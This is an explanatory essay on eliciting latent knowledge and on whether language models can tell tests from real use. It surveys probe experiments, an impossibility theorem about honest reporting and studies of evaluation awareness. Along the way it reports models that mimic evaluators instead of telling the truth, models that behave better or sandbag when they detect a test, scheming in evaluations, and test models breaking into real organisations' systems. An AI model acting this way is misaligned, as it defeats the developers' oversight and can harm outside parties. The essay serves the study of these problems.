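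On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues describe the remaining gap inconsistently. Their discussion puts all four methods well below the model trained on true answers, but their summary table lists them as close to it. On the stories, the probe for failed tampering did best but fell far short of the nearly perfect score possible with true answers. Probes trained only on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate the fakes above the real successes.

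None of the new methods helped much on the functions dataset, where even the model trained on true answers did badly. That is discouraging, because Roger and colleagues considered this dataset the closest to a problem that developers would soon face. But the models had only 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and the team constructed the fakes instead of training an AI to tamper. The results are therefore weak evidence of what would work on today's much larger models.

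### A diagram of who can see what

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, circles stand for facts about the environment, squares for decisions, and diamonds for the reward used in training. Arrows show what depends on what, and arrows into a decision show what information the decision-maker has.

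The main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the temperature, rainfall and wind, and the AI receives measurements of all three. In the diagram of this setup, arrows run from the measurements and the question to the AI's answer. The developers see the same measurements but have no record of the sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

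In their terms, the sunshine is latent for the developers. A fact is latent for a particular person, and it can stop being latent for them. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in Uranus's orbit before Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in September 1846. In a diagram, the telescope adds an arrow from Neptune to Galle's decision.

An AI is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward after any change to its environment. Suppose the AI learns that the wind gauge has jammed and always reads "no wind". If its reward depends on matching a second weather station, which serves the same purpose as the shaded thermometer in the greenhouse, a robustly capable AI will stop repeating the gauge's reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements. If its reward depends on matching the jammed gauge, it will keep answering "no wind".

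### Truthful answers and honest ones

Friedl and colleagues give the AI its own diagram of the world, which may differ from the true one. An answer *y* to a question about Y is truthful if Y = *y*. It is honest if *y* is the AI's best guess. If *o* is everything the AI observes and Pr_A is the probability according to its own diagram, *y* is honest when

Pr_A(Y = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr_A(Y = *ŷ* | *o*) for every other possible answer *ŷ*.

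An AI that assigns probabilities of 0.6 to sunshine and 0.2 each to rain and fog is honest if it answers "sunshine", even if it rained. A football referee is honest when he passes on a linesman's mistaken offside call in good faith. A referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes is also honest when he overrules their correct call.

Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide when the AI's observations are enough to settle the answer and the AI is capable enough. The proof builds on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an agent must have a nearly correct causal model if its reward stays within a small amount δ of the best possible, whatever changes in its environment. The errors in the model's probabilities are at most some constant *c* times δ. Since the observations settle the answer, the true answer has a real probability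 of 1, so the AI gives it a probability of at least 1 − *c*δ and gives any other answer at most *c*δ. The AI's best guess is therefore correct whenever *c*δ is below one half. For example, if *c* is 10 and δ is 0.02, the AI gives the true answer a probability of at least 0.8 and any other answer at most 0.2.

Correct feedback can encourage honesty even in an AI that doesn't meet these conditions. If an infallible video review checks every call, the referee does best by giving his best guess, whatever he believes about his linesmen. But the developers have no such review for the questions they most want to ask.

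### What is impossible

The impossibility results add an evaluator to the diagram. The evaluator makes its own best guess, and the AI earns a reward for matching it. Friedl and colleagues call an AI that always gives the evaluator's best guess an evaluation simulator. The human simulator in the vault is an example.

They first consider an evaluator that makes mistakes during training. If the AI can learn to predict those mistakes, every AI that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator, as happened with the five missed photographs. If the mistakes are random and nobody could predict them, honesty may still be the best policy.

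The main theorem states that training may produce an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and if the training method does not distinguish between AIs that do as well as possible in training. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. The same policies are best for both goals throughout training, so the training method rules out neither, but the goals require different answers when the evaluator is wrong.

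Friedl and colleagues summarise the result as showing that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI. The short proof depends almost entirely on the assumption of indifference, but real training methods aren't indifferent. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which networks learned simpler functions first, so training may be more likely to produce one of two equally successful reporters than the other. The theorem also doesn't estimate how likely an evaluation simulator is, and a chance of one in a million would be consistent with it.

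The other assumptions mostly make the problem easier. One is that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so nobody has to translate a description of atoms into one of diamonds. Others are that the AI is never wrong about what it observes and that every question refers unambiguously to one variable. Relaxing these assumptions is unlikely to help the developers. The theorems that draw on Richens and Everitt's work also require that the AI's answers affect nothing except its reward, which wouldn't be true of a vault that acts on those answers.

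### Ways around the theorem

Developers could deliberately favour the direct translator on grounds other than its score. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to do this, and find a weakness in each:

| What training would penalise | Why it might favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a dictionary | If the predictor's model of the world is vast, the dictionary may be larger than the model of human reasoning |
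| Use of states that the predictor computes late | The simulator has to wait for the finished footage | If the robber disables the camera before the theft, a reporter can tell early on that no viewer will notice |
| Inconsistent answers across episodes | The simulator reports a theft only when the tape is visible, even if two episodes are otherwise alike | A bad reporter can learn to keep its answers consistent |

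Given these weaknesses, none of the penalties is guaranteed to rule out the simulator. Each could still make it less likely, and together they might make it much less likely, but that would depend on what real predictors are like, not on whether someone can imagine an exception.

Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to give feedback on internal states, a kind of feedback the theorem doesn't cover. This approach is promising if researchers already know which state is the AI's belief about the diamond. If they find the state by training a probe on the 1,000 labelled episodes, the probe is just a small reporter, and it may have found what a viewer would conclude instead of what the AI believes. To tell which it found, researchers would need evidence from interventions or from how the predictor uses the state when it plans.

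Developers can also extend training to more of the cases in which the evaluator would otherwise be wrong, for example by having someone open the vault after an episode and look. This removes the ambiguity for any trick the owner can check for later, but Friedl and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to observe every fact they want to ask about.

Harris and colleagues instead tell the model how good its evaluator is. In one experiment, a model had to judge whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. The prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was, on a scale called *s*. When the user was wrong, saying so earned 1 point, and agreeing earned *s* points. During training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, so agreeing with a wrong answer sometimes earned more than correcting it. Afterwards, the team told the model that the evaluator wasn't suggestible at all, a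 case it had never seen in training.

The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the descriptions. Randomly shuffled descriptions gave 47.6%, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the improvement did not appear in three of the nine training runs. In a second experiment, the method raised the even-handedness score of a model trained on politically slanted articles from 49.8% to 64.8%, still below the 82.0% it scored before any of this training.

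These results are encouraging for limiting the damage from known flaws in feedback, but they don't yet have much bearing on the vault. Harris and colleagues knew the correct sums and built them into the reward, and the correct answer earned the highest reward whenever *s* was below 1. The vault's owner has no cases with known correct answers for tricks that nobody can detect. A model told to answer for a perfect evaluator might report where the diamond is, or it might report what an exceptionally careful viewer would believe.

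### Can a model tell that someone is testing it?

The same question arises about whether a model is in a test or in real use. This matters to AI developers because they rely partly on tests to decide whether to release a model, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does after release. It might also deliberately do worse, to hide its capabilities.

Whether a message is part of a test depends on why someone sent it. The model receives only the text, which is evidence of the sender's purpose in roughly the way that the camera footage is evidence about the diamond.

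When asked, models can often tell tests from real use. In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, nine leading models sorted 1,000 transcripts into these two categories. The best AUROC was about 0.83 overall and about 0.95 on transcripts of agentic tasks. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, gives that study's upper estimate for humans as about 0.92. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 746 transcripts and a newer set of 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family did best.

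Some of this success may come from recognising which model wrote the transcript. Li and colleagues had six models each judge real-use transcripts from all six. Every judge found those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the least like a test. Across the whole experiment, the writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in the judgments, when ideally it would explain none. The effect remained when another model rewrote up to nine messages at the end of a conversation. If a dataset's tests mostly come from one model and its real conversations from another, a judge could score well by telling the two models apart.

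Asking a model to classify a transcript also draws its attention to the possibility of a test, so researchers look for models that raise the subject themselves. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs where it schemed. They also cite the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. According to the card, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures are a lower limit on how often models recognise a test, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1% of the time.

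### A test, or something that looks like one

Researchers can use linear probes to look for signs that a model recognizes a test. In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues found that such probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal states of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Chaudhary and colleagues reported that the signal grew predictably with model size, from 270 million to 70 billion parameters.

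But test questions usually look different from ordinary requests. Many are multiple-choice questions or neatly worded arithmetic problems, while people using a chatbot write more loosely. A probe could succeed by detecting the layout. Devbunova separated the two by having a language model rewrite real users' requests as benchmark questions, without changing what they asked for. She also included opening lines from a set of test dialogues, which are tests in an informal style. She then trained probes on the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways:

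| Prompts | Usual training: called tests | Balanced training: called tests |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Informal test dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Probes are usually trained to distinguish benchmark questions from real requests. A probe trained this way labeled nearly every real request rewritten in benchmark format as a test and failed to flag any test written as informal dialogue, so it was detecting benchmark format. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect. Length doesn't explain the result either, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and real requests used in training.

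The probe trained on a balanced mix of all four kinds of example got most cases right. Devbunova's conclusion that it learned the underlying difference between tests and real use seems too strong, because both kinds of real request came from one collection of conversations, and the probe's new examples came from the same four sources as its training examples. A probe that recognised the topics people raise in that collection would do just as well. The informal dialogues are also doubtful examples of tests, since Devbunova kept only their opening lines, as an approximation.

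*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) controls its training examples more carefully. Its probe is trained on 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic, and differ only in wording that suggests a test or real use. This rules out layout as an explanation. But some of the test versions explicitly mention a benchmark or a test, so the probe may respond to mentions of tests. A useful check would be to run the probe on a teacher's request for help writing an exam, which mentions a test but is an example of real use.

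Larger models may rely less on layout, which would limit what anyone can infer from Devbunova's single model with 8 billion parameters. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) makes this claim in its title, but its method includes comparing a standard set of mathematics problems with real conversations, which differ in format as well as purpose.

Li and colleagues cite several studies, including Anthropic's, in which strengthening or removing a direction associated with test awareness changed how a model behaved in safety-relevant situations. This is good evidence that the models use the direction, but weaker evidence that it represents being tested, because a model that had learned to behave well whenever a prompt looks like a benchmark would respond to these interventions in the same way.

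To separate the purpose of prompts from their appearance, researchers need tests that look like real use and real use that looks like a test. If developers build a test by replaying real requests exactly, the prompts contain no information about whether they are a test, so no amount of computation could let the model find out. Such a test would be ideal for the developers, and it would also show whether the model's "this is a test" state follows purpose or appearance.

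A model can also do harm by mistaking the real world for a simulation. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that models undergoing cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of real organisations. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a test because it has detected that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. It could behave the same way towards a real company that it wrongly took for part of a simulation.

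In a case like that, "this is a test" could be true in one sense and false in another. A state with the content "someone is testing me" is correct, because developers are testing the model, but a state with the content "nothing I do here affects anyone" is mistaken. Both are true in an ordinary test, so a probe trained on ordinary tests would fit either.
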